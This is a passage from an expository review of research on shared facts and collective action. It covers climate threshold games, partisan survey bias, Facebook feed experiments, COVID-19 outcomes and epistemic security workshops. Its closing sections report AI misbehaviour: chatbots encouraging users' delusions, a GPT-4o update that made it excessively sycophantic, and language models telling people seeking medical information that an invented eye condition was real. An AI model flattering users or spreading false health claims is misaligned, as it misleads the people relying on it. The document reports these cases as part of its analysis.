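The payoffs also show that common knowledge stops helping when the group can succeed without everyone paying. If the group needs all six players and all of them pay, each ends up with 60 cents, and anyone who holds out makes everyone worse off, including herself. If the group needs only four and exactly four pay, each of them gets 40 cents while the two who kept their money get 70. Each player is then tempted to keep her money, even if she knows that everyone has read the rules. This is closer to the problem of Hume's farmers.

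### A disaster with a known or unknown threshold

Some groups fail even though all their members have the same information and know that they do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players weren't told that the game stood for climate change.

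Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges and knew they weren't binding. The researchers ran the game in four versions, with ten groups in each. They either fixed the loss at €15 or drew it from between €10 and €20, and either fixed the threshold at 150 chips or drew it from between 100 and 200. After the players had bought their chips, a wheel that the whole group could watch determined any uncertain values.

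| What was uncertain | Mean target proposed | Mean pledge per player | Mean total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one player fell far short. When they didn't know it, they proposed more but bought about half as much, and 75% to 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

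The payoffs explain the collapse. With a known threshold of 150, a player who buys her share of 15 chips spends €6, and if everyone else does the same, she finishes with €32.50. If she alone buys nothing, the group falls short and she finishes with €22.75. She therefore has good reason to keep her pledge, and the other players know that she does.

With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, no single chip decides the outcome. Once the group has bought 100, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip's ordinary benefit adds €0.05. A €1 chip therefore earns its buyer €0.20 and the group €2. If the ten players bought every chip, each would finish with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any, but each would rather someone else bought the expensive ones.

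So the groups failed because a fact was missing, not because anyone was unsure what the others had heard. Not knowing how bad the disaster would be did no harm, but not knowing the threshold that would trigger it turned a coordination problem into a conflict between each player's interests and the group's. A source that truthfully told everyone the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range would leave that conflict in place.

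Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues studied an earlier version of this kind of game in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* and also found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold generally reduced success, most of all when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

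Reducing uncertainty about a tipping point can abruptly improve cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than a critical width and fail if it was wider. Their experiment strongly supported the prediction, with behaviour changing sharply around that width.

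In the 2012 game, halving the range of possible thresholds, to between 125 and 175, raises the value of an expensive chip to its buyer from €0.20 to only €0.35. The chip pays for itself only when the range is less than about 16 chips wide, roughly from 142 to 158. Research that halved the uncertainty about the climate threshold would be a scientific achievement, but it might do nothing for cooperation. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks this uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero for cooperation to succeed, and that it never will.

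These groups would have done better with a confident false claim than with the truth. If all ten members had believed that the threshold was exactly 200, each would have had good reason to buy 20 chips, and the group would have avoided the disaster wherever the wheel stopped. But this works only while nobody discovers that the figure is false, and a figure that was too low would have led the group into the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

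### Persuasion, publicity and wrong beliefs about other people

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether a public message works because it persuades each listener or because each listener knows that others have heard it. Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tried to separate the two with a radio drama about violence against women. According to Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms*, the study took place in May and June 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in Oaxaca, Mexico. Arias and a local partner organisation produced an hour-long audio soap opera in a setting the villagers would recognise. Some people received it on a CD to hear in private, while others heard it in public, including at a community meeting.

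Arias then surveyed 340 people in 200 households and found no evidence that hearing the programme privately changed anyone's views. Public transmission, however, increased rejection of violence and support for gender equality, sometimes without people meeting. This suggests that public transmission changed views by letting people know their neighbours had heard the same message.

The study divided only 340 people among four groups, so it could have missed a modest effect of private listening. Part of the comparison also rests on a natural experiment rather than random assignment, so the people who heard the public version may have differed in other ways. The study measured survey answers rather than joint action. Public transmission also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, which Arias hadn't expected, perhaps because a programme addressed to the whole village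 suggested that the problem was widespread there.

People can also fail to act because they are wrong about what others think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied this among young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most privately supported women working outside the home, but they held back because they overestimated how many other men disapproved. When the researchers told them what other men thought, they became more willing to help their wives look for work. The correction worked without a new argument for women's employment or a public announcement.

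The correction changed what each man believed about other men's opinions, but he didn't learn from it whether the other men had been corrected too. In a different setting, that can matter. Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, ran a field experiment with 5,201 women in 150 villages in Kyrgyzstan. They gave each woman one of two real expert estimates of the share of people in the country who wanted women to be more politically active: one in ten or seven in ten. They also told some of the women that others in their community were receiving the same information. Then they recorded who came to community meetings.

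Without that extra sentence, women who heard the high estimate thought support was 5.1 percentage points higher than women who heard the low one did, but they were no more likely to attend. When women also believed that others had heard the estimate, the gap in attendance between the two groups grew by 3 points. If publicity had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.098), so this result is weak by the usual standard of one in twenty.

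The more convincing result is less encouraging. Among women who heard the low estimate of support, believing that the whole village had heard it too cut attendance by 3.6 points (p = 0.006). Among those who heard the high estimate, the same belief made no significant difference.

Esenaliev and colleagues think that women anticipate how neighbours will react. In a separate exercise with 3,760 women, they asked participants to imagine that they opposed women's activism and saw a woman at a political meeting. Participants were more willing to punish her if they also imagined that the village shared their opposition. Neighbours can see who attends a meeting, so a woman has to consider what they believe other neighbours will tolerate. The Saudi and Kyrgyz experiments don't establish that private corrections work for household decisions and fail for public ones, because neighbours can also see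 a wife go out to work, and the experiments differ in many other respects.

### Uncertain facts and rival facts

The students in Magdeburg didn't know the threshold, but they all had the same range, could see that the others had it, and trusted the wheel. None of the laboratory games described so far gave players contradictory facts, as epistemic fragmentation in the wider sense does, so their success rates aren't estimates of how often a divided public would coordinate.

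The payoffs of the climate game can show how conflicting beliefs about the facts might harm coordination. Suppose five of the ten players are certain that the threshold is 120, the other five are certain that it is 180, and the true threshold is 150. If nobody can see what the others believe, each player assumes that all ten have the same figure. Five players buy 12 chips each and five buy 18 each. The two errors cancel, so the group reaches exactly 150 and nobody finds out that the players disagreed.

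If the players can see one another's pledges, as the real players could, the five who believe the threshold is 180 see their colleagues pledge only 12 chips each. Even if these five bought all 20 chips the rules allow, they would expect a total of 160, which they believe is too low to prevent disaster. They therefore have no reason to buy the expensive chips. If they still buy the ten cheap ones, as many of the real students did when the threshold was uncertain, the group reaches 110 and everyone loses €15. Cooperation failed because the disagreement became visible, even though no one became greedier or had worse information.

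This is a constructed case, and real players might notice the disagreement and revise their figures, depending on how they regard the other side's information. In one laboratory experiment, three players each received a private signal about how much a public good was worth. The signals were related to the true value but could be wrong, so they could conflict. The players could then message one another. Their messages were largely truthful and influenced contributions, even though each player stood to gain by exaggerating. When the researchers raised the reward for exaggerating, the players became less truthful and talking helped less.

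Those players knew that all the signals came from the same source and that any of them could be wrong, so they had reason to take conflicting messages seriously. The passenger on the flight to Memphis had no such reason, because he trusted one source and doubted the other. An experiment closer to his case would split a group in two, give each half contradictory facts from a source it had already learned to trust, and let the halves talk before they had to act together.

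The Kyrgyz experiment told some women one in ten and others seven in ten, figures that can't both be close to the truth. But Esenaliev and colleagues measured whether each woman attended a meeting, not whether women who had heard different figures could work together.

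## Surveys and field data on factual division and collective decisions

American voters have disagreed about facts as well as policies for decades, and crime is a clear example. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that the share of Republicans who thought national crime was rising fell by 36 points within a year. According to The Washington Times (2025), it fell from 90% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 29% to 46%, narrowing the gap between the parties from 61 points to 8.

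Between the two polls, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, but the trend in crime didn't change. FBI data show a 4.5% fall in 2024, and murder rates have been dropping since 2023 (The Marshall Project, 2025). Some Republicans may have learned late that crime was falling, but that can't explain why more Democrats came to believe it was rising. Gallup found the same reversal under earlier presidents.

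Democrats and Republicans also differ in their beliefs about measles. Axios' *Measles misinformation taking hold amid outbreak* (2025) describes a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 71% of Democrats but 49% of Republicans knew that the United States had more measles cases than in recent years. In the same poll, 35% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats wrongly thought it definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism.

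Few of these people are certain, however. In a later poll, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults about four false vaccine claims. Fewer than one in ten called any of them definitely true, and at least half answered each with "probably true" or "probably false". KFF puts 44% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats in a "mixed middle", whose answers vary and are mostly unsure. A good part of the division on vaccines is therefore between people who are confident of the right answer and people who are unsure.

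### Answers given to support a party

A respondent who tells a pollster that crime is up may believe it or may just be criticizing the president. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to distinguish the two in national surveys in 2004 and 2008. They asked about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance, and offered a randomly chosen group $1 or $2 for each correct answer.

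They counted an error as congenial if it flattered the respondent's party and uncongenial if it did the reverse. George W. Bush was president, so a Republican who underestimated unemployment made a congenial error, as did a Democrat who overestimated it. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment reduced the bias by almost half, to 6.1 points.

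In 2008, another group got no money, only a note on the screen saying that accurate answers were really important. Bias was 3.4 points in that group and 3.8 in the paid group, compared with 9.9 among people who got neither. Each group had only a few hundred people, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but the note seems to have worked about as well as payment. Both worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics. Those who knew little gave equally biased answers with or without the note or payment, presumably because they had no better information.

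Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that paying people for correct answers cut the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half. In a second experiment they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80%. Many people had evidently been guessing in their party's favour. Two voters who both admit they don't know the unemployment rate no longer contradict each other, but they still have no shared fact to rely on.

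Paying people for correct answers has less effect in some settings. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which participants could choose among news articles, some from partisan sources. Payment narrowed the partisan divide only slightly, and people who could earn money were just as likely to pick a partisan source as people who couldn't, as one would expect if they sincerely thought that source would best help them answer correctly. Payment gives people a reason to say what they believe, and perhaps to think harder, but it doesn't change whom they trust.

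Polls that don't pay people for correct answers exaggerate how divided Americans are over facts, perhaps by half on the economic questions of 2004 to 2012. That estimate may not hold for crime in 2025 or for vaccines. Party loyalty also seems to distort judgement by different amounts at different times. In a study covered by Nieman Lab, Angelucci, Gutmann and Prat gave people a true and a false news story and asked which was true. People were 4% more likely to get it right if the true story favoured their party, and 11% more likely in the days before the 2020 election.

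Insincere answers can still damage common ground. If a Democrat says at work that crime is soaring, her Republican colleague can't tell that she would have answered differently if a survey had paid her $2 for a correct answer, so he has to base his plans on what she says.

In *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*, Shearer (2025) reports that 80% of 9,482 American adults held this view. Almost the same share said this of Trump and Clinton supporters in 2016. Among those who held the view in 2025, 67% said a major reason was that voters interpret the same information differently, and 53% said a major reason was that voters get different information.

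These answers show what people expect of one another but not how large they think the disagreement is, so we can't tell whether they overestimated it, as the Saudi men overestimated other men's disapproval of working wives. Still, someone who thinks half the country rejects basic facts has less reason to attempt anything that depends on other people accepting those facts.

*State of the Facts 2026* (2026), an AP-NORC poll of 1,036 American adults, found that 54% blamed political division more on different beliefs about how to address the country's problems, while 43% blamed it more on people relying on different facts.

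### Whether social media divide people over facts

Partisan gaps of this kind are older than social media, so Facebook can't have created them, though it might have made them worse. Unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan. In 1988 survey data that Prior and colleagues cite, more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, compared with only about 30% of strong Democrats.

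Facebook and Instagram normally order posts by an algorithm that predicts what will hold each user's interest. During the 2020 election, academics working with the platforms' parent company, now called Meta, altered what tens of thousands of consenting users saw. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some users the newest posts first for three months from late September. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party didn't measurably change.

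In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts, again for three months. People saw far less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the filter bubble more directly by cutting posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for 23,377 users. After three months, they found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had specified in advance, including belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects, so the results are not merely inconclusive.

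However, each experiment only compared users whose feeds had changed with users whose feeds hadn't, in the same country at the same time, so it couldn't detect effects that Facebook had on both groups equally. Suppose a false story about ballots spreads on Facebook and a candidate then repeats it on television. A user whose feed left it out will still hear it from the candidate or a relative. The experiment would then find no difference between her and other users, even if the story wouldn't have spread without Facebook. Three months may also be too short to undo views that users had formed over ten years on the site.

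Facebook also changed its standard algorithm during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that emergency measures around the election reduced the misinformation that ordinary users saw. For part of the study, users on chronological feeds were therefore being compared with people whose standard feed contained less misinformation than usual.

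None of this shows that the platform as a whole divides people. The experiments make it doubtful that adjusting one person's feed for a few months would bring her much closer to her opponents. They provide very little evidence about what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, and it is hard to see how anyone could run that experiment with a proper comparison group.

A larger change in the news people watch can alter their factual beliefs, at least temporarily. In *The manifold effects of partisan media on viewers' beliefs and attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2022) paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News $15 an hour to watch CNN in September 2020. The viewers became about five percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer long-lasting effects from Covid-19, a subject CNN had covered more than Fox. Most of the measured changes had disappeared two months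 later, after the payments stopped and the viewers returned to their old habits. Partisans can evidently learn from the other side's news sources, but few will watch them without being paid.

### The pandemic as a test

Americans faced a common problem in Covid-19 but heard conflicting accounts of how serious it was. In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) used smartphone location data to measure how often people left home. People in areas with more Republicans distanced less, even after the researchers adjusted for population density, state policies, and local cases and deaths. In a survey, Republicans also reported distancing less than Democrats did, and they thought their own risk was lower and expected the pandemic to be less severe.

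Allcott and colleagues argue that when people's beliefs differ, the same amount of social distancing requires a greater total sacrifice. Suppose that the first outing Ana gives up in a week is a sacrifice of 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, and that the same is true of Ben. If each gives up five, they avoid ten outings for a total sacrifice of 30. If Ana is frightened and gives up eight while Ben thinks the danger is exaggerated and gives up two, they still avoid ten, but the total rises to 39 because Ana gives up outings she badly wants while Ben still takes some he cares little about. The increase is the same whichever of them is right about the virus.

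Excess death rates also came to differ by party. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, matched 538,159 deaths from 2018 to 2021 with voter registrations from 2017. They compared deaths with the number expected given party, age and county. The parties' excess death rates did not clearly differ before all adults could get a vaccine. From May 2021, when vaccines were open to all adults, the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points higher than the Democratic rate, or 43% higher in relative terms. The gap was widest in counties with low vaccination rates, and most of it came from Ohio.

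The timing points to vaccination. It also suggests that the earlier difference in distancing, though real, did not produce a detectable difference in deaths in these two states. But Wallace and colleagues didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated, and death certificates don't record why someone declined the vaccine, so belief in a false claim about it is only one possible reason.

Local conditions could also explain some of the difference in distancing that remained after the adjustments, because the virus struck some dense, Democratic cities first and people in rural counties had less reason to stay at home. They are a much weaker explanation for the deaths, since Wallace and colleagues accounted for county as well as age.

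People's behaviour depends on their interests as well as their beliefs. Someone who stocks shelves has to leave home to work, however accurate her view of the virus, and smartphone data can't distinguish her from a neighbour who thinks the pandemic is a hoax. But the vaccine was free, and half of the people in the death records were 78 or older, so few of them can have skipped it because of work.

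Values are harder to rule out, because two people may agree exactly on the risk and still disagree about how much freedom to give up to reduce it. Separating values from facts requires comparing people with similar politics who heard different things about the virus. Fox News viewers made this comparison possible. In February 2020, Tucker Carlson was warning his evening audience about the virus, while Sean Hannity, another evening host on the network, played the threat down until the middle of March.

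*Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) found that Sean Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour in response to the coronavirus later than other Fox viewers, and Tucker Carlson's viewers earlier. Counties where more people watched Hannity relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths in the first weeks. People who prefer Hannity might differ in other ways, so the researchers used differences between counties in when people usually watch television, which affect how many happen to see his show. If those viewing habits have no other connection with the spread of the virus, what people heard about the danger affected how many of them died.

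This is the strongest evidence here that differences in factual belief, and not just in values, can change how a population fares in a crisis. It covers only a few weeks and compares counties rather than individuals. It also concerns correlated error as much as division, because Hannity's viewers could have agreed with one another about the virus while relying on a shared source that was wrong.

Trust in institutions is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from factual division, because it helps determine which facts people accept. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another more. Official ratings of countries' preparedness were much weaker predictors. In the United States, KFF found that 46% of adults without a health care provider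 they trust thought it at least probably true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of adults who had one. The relationship held after KFF adjusted for party, education and insurance.

Americans' trust in official sources also changes with the party in power. In AP-NORC polls, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in federal agencies for information about the government rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A federal warning about a new virus would therefore have found a more receptive audience among Democrats in 2024 and among Republicans in 2026.

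If distrust leads someone to believe that a vaccine kills, and she refuses it because of that belief, then both the distrust and the false belief contributed to her refusal. Distinguishing the two causes matters for choosing a response. A correct figure from the agency she distrusts will do little to change her mind, but a doctor she knows might have more success.

Beliefs may also follow from decisions. In KFF's 2026 poll, 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine thought it at least probable that the measles vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 30% of parents who kept up to date. Some of the first group may have missed an appointment for other reasons and taken comfort in the claim afterwards. Nearly a third of the parents who kept up to date did so even though they leaned towards a belief that would be a reason not to vaccinate. In the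 same poll, belief in this myth was more common among people who ask AI tools for health advice every week (35%) than among those who never do (20%), but again it is unclear which came first.

The pandemic is also difficult to use as evidence about coordination. A vaccine protects the person who takes it whatever the neighbours do, and going out becomes safer when other people stay at home. Neither choice resembles carrying the old man downstairs, where one person's effort is useless without the other's. The extra Republican deaths in Ohio show what can happen when many individuals decline a useful treatment, possibly because of their beliefs, but they aren't an example of two groups failing at something that both wanted and neither could do alone.

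Showing that would require comparing joint decisions made with and without agreement on the facts, while the stakes, interests and trust stayed the same. The historical record has no such pairs, which is one reason researchers also stage crisis exercises. It does include occasional joint decisions made despite factual division. On 25 March 2020, US senators voted 96 to 0 for a relief package of about $2 trillion. Their voters were divided that spring over how dangerous COVID-19 was, but neither party wanted mass bankruptcy, and a senator could vote for the money without settling how many people would die.

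## Expert scenarios and arguments about long-term risk

When there are no comparable historical cases, researchers can invent a crisis and ask specialists how it would unfold. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory did this in a series of workshops. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) used the results to set out the idea of epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the processes behind reliable information.

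In CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary of the work, the organisers argue that people are less likely to act together if they lack shared beliefs about the nature of a crisis or whether a proposed response would work.

The workshops covered six scenarios: a global health crisis, an economic collapse, a character assassination, a state campaign of fake news, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each one, participants mapped the groups involved and how they affect one another. Adversaries were red, groups trying to contain the crisis were blue, and the public and other affected groups were green. Participants then looked for weak points on the red and blue sides and marked possible interventions in yellow. On a map of a health crisis, for instance, people selling a fake cure might be red, a health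 agency blue and patients green, with a fine for the sellers in yellow.

Several weaknesses turned up repeatedly. Attention is scarce, so a true warning competes with everything else on a person's phone, and publishers sacrifice accuracy to get noticed. Insular groups form online and reject information that challenges their views. Recommendation algorithms and language-processing systems also make it harder to judge how much to trust a source.

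These weaknesses damage common ground in different ways. If attention is scarce, Ana can't assume that Ben read the warning, even if his phone received it. If Ben belongs to an insular group, he may read the warning but reject it. Even a public message can fail to create common ground if people doubt its source. Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* describes a person who receives an emergency text warning of a nuclear strike on the nearest city and suspects it is fake. Everyone in the area may have received the same message, but each person also has to guess how many of the others believed it.

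Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, want to explain how people exploit the chains of testimony, certification and unspoken trust behind a public claim. For example, a forged emergency alert does damage because people have good reason to believe real ones. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that echo chambers and the spread of misinformation don't adequately describe such problems.

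### A run on the banks

In September 2025 the think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) repeated the exercise with 30 experts from industry, academia and government. Seger (2026) reported the results in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* the following January. This time there were four scenarios. In one, deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) and coordinated disinformation blame a minority community for a far-right chemical attack. In another, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence cause the legal system to break down. In a third, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

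*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the fourth, a financial crash. In it, hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible stories about British financial institutions over a long period. Small but real thefts from bank accounts then become public, and the attackers present them as evidence of a cover-up, so people stop believing official reassurances. Panic spreads through social media, messaging apps and deepfakes of trusted financial figures. So many customers withdraw or transfer money that the banks' systems cannot cope. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this as confirmation of the collapse.

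A bank run is a coordination problem, because a bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once. Suppose there is a false rumour that Ana's bank is in trouble. The bank is sound, but it could repay only a fifth of its deposits today. Ana should leave her money there if she expects few people to withdraw, but she should join the queue if she expects half of them to, even if she knows the rumour is false. Knowing this is therefore not enough to keep her at home unless she also expects other customers to believe it. A denial from the Treasury might help if people trust the Treasury. If they don't, every customer will take the denial as a sign that the others are worried too.

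This scenario is at least as much about correlated error as about a failure of shared belief. By the end the customers do have common ground, because they all think the banks are failing and expect one another to think so. If the public had been so fragmented that half of it never heard the rumour, the run might well have been slower.

Seger bases each step on a real trend or precedent. In 2019, false rumours about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp, and a real fall in the bank's share price made them more credible. Customers withdrew money, but the bank remained solvent. A deepfake of the consumer finance expert Martin Lewis helped persuade one person to put £76,000 into a fund that didn't exist.

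But precedents for single steps are weak evidence of how likely the whole sequence is. If the story has six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the crash happens about 12% of the time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of a pathway to AI catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest. Seger writes that if the crash hasn't happened yet, it's because the right combination of factors hasn't aligned, which may be true but could be said of almost any imagined disaster.

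She adds that similar exercises have been predictive, anticipating communication failures during COVID-19 and something like the riots that followed a killing in Southport in 2024. The 2020 report came out seven months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, so it can't serve as a forecast made before the pandemic, whatever the participants had said earlier. Six broad scenarios are also likely to resemble something that happens later. A fair test would require researchers to define in advance what counts as a correct prediction and to report the incorrect ones too.

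The exercises are better at finding weaknesses that nobody is responsible for. Epistemic wargaming, a related method, is designed for this. According to *Diagnosing Strategic Miscalculation with epistemic Wargaming* (2026), it exposes how players allocate their attention and isn't meant to surface correct answers. After the Southport attack, officials were slow to release information, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that the UK still has no clear system for resolving uncertainty at such moments, and no single institution responsible for keeping reliable information visible. It is useful to find such gaps before the next emergency, even if any particular scenario is improbable.

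The two exercises differed mainly in their recommendations, though each listed seven. The 2020 list consists mostly of methods and expertise to develop: discouraging the spread of falsehoods, helping people recognise trustworthy sources, making reliable information more prominent, watching for attacks, and training and connecting specialists. The 2026 list names areas of government policy, including local news, cybersecurity, digital signatures that show where content came from, crisis protocols for online platforms, and civil contingency planning. By then the organisers also had to consider generative AI and AI-assisted hacking.

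In Seger's bank run scenario, however, AI is mainly a weapon for attackers. Nobody in the story asks a chatbot whether their bank is safe, though that is surely one of the first things many customers would now do. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes separate recommendations that do cover this case, including that AI companies show prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events. A warning may make Ana more careful, but she still wouldn't know what the other customers have heard.

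### Seger's threshold argument

It would be natural to think that epistemic security matters because things are getting worse. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that it would matter even if they weren't. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, and a cause area is a field that donors and researchers choose to work on.) Her argument, with one unstated premise added, runs as follows:

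1. A society needs some minimum level of epistemic security to prepare for and respond to the dangers it faces.
2. That minimum is rising, because the dangers are growing.
3. The society's actual level won't rise as fast.
4. So the society will come to lack the epistemic security it needs, even if its present state isn't dire and the threats to it don't get much worse.

The claim that every danger requires some minimum of common ground is plausible, but the minimum depends on how many people have to act. Seger mentions that a well-aimed rocket might deflect an asteroid. That would take a space agency and a government willing to pay, and most of the public could still believe the asteroid was a hoax. A pandemic requires much more common ground, because millions of people have to change what they do. A technical fix that needs fewer people can therefore lower the minimum without making anyone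 better informed.

The staircase game shows how the minimum could rise. Ana needs to be two-thirds sure that Ben will go, so an e-mail that he reads 90% of the time is enough. If the water is more dangerous and she loses 50 instead of 5 by going alone, she needs to be 94% sure. The same e-mail is then no longer enough, even though Ben is just as likely to read it.

But a greater danger can also make joint action more valuable. If a successful rescue is worth 40 instead of 4 and Ana still loses 5 by acting alone, she needs to be only 13% sure of Ben. If the rescue is worth 40 and she loses 50 by acting alone, she needs to be 57% sure, which is still less than in the original game. In this game, the confidence she needs rises only if the loss from acting alone grows faster than the benefit of acting together.

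A stronger reason to think the minimum is rising is that some dangers allow no second attempt. A society that responds well to 95% of its crises will do fine if it can recover from the rest. But if it faces ten crises and can't recover from mishandling any of them, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving them all. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to respond well 99.5% of the time. This supports Seger's premise for catastrophes that could end a civilisation, but much less for floods and bank runs.

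The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the actual level of epistemic security won't keep up with the minimum required. Seger concedes in *Exploring epistemic security* that good information is easier to make available than ever, and that the world is more epistemically secure than before in this respect. She thinks the problem is people's ability to tell good information from falsehood. Nobody has a unit for adding up these gains and losses, let alone for comparing the total with a minimum.

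Sienicki and Sienicki face the same difficulty when they compare the capabilities of AI systems with society's capacity to control them. They admit that there is no agreed measure of either, and that a widening gap doesn't establish that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still leave enough margin. Similarly, a society could lose much of its margin of epistemic security and still have enough. Seger's argument is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how soon the shortfall will come.

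Even if the shortfall were certain, epistemic security wouldn't be a priority unless somebody knew how to fix it. The organisers of the 2020 workshops warned that a solution to one vulnerability might make another worse. For example, they suggested penalties for knowingly spreading false information, but a government may also use those penalties on its critics, and the penalties would give distrustful citizens a new reason for distrust. Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, examines when states are justified in using their power against threats to epistemic security. *Democratising Risk* criticises existential risk research more broadly for simplistic, threat-based models that fall short of good practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science.

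### Three futures for shared reality

Seger's argument doesn't depend on present conditions getting worse, but others argue that AI is worsening them. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), two of whom work in psychiatry and one in computing, think that AI is loosening the criteria by which people decide what is real, what counts as evidence and whom to believe. They describe three trajectories.

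In atomisation, communities of belief break up into countless pairs of one person and one AI system, each pair with its own standards for judging what is true. The three researchers consider this the most extreme and harmful outcome. It would be worse than fragmentation over facts, because two people who disagree about a fact can look for evidence that both accept, whereas people in different pairs would no longer agree on what counts as evidence.

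The second trajectory is a proliferation of paracosms, elaborate imaginary worlds that people build and inhabit together, like the kingdoms the Brontë siblings invented as children. Many small groups would each sustain their own reality, but none would grow large enough to become the basis of a public world. The third, which Pollak and colleagues call cosmopoiesis, is "perhaps the most hopeful". One or more of the new frameworks would become so widespread that laws and institutions reorganised around it, and people would share criteria again, or at least have a common way to map their disagreements.

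They describe how a chatbot could start this process. In religious communities, making an unseen being feel real takes months or years of practice, because the believer has to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately. Users then publish what they have written with it, people with similar experiences find one another, and their texts may end up in the training data of later models.

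The evidence is mostly clinical cases in which chatbots encouraged delusions, and online "spiral" communities devoted to the spiritual awakening of AI. Some members trace their change of outlook to April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, but nobody has measured whether there was a surge in such changes. Pollak and colleagues admit it isn't clear how far the online material reflects life offline. They assign no probabilities to the trajectories. They also disclose that Shanahan works for Google's parent company and owns shares in it, and that the other two have received research funding from OpenAI.

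One of their own examples shows shared error rather than atomisation. In 2024, academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and language models later told people seeking medical information that the condition was real. Those people got the same false answer from a common source. Shared error is a risk for cosmopoiesis too, since institutions could reorganise around a mistaken framework.

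### A survey of 21 experts

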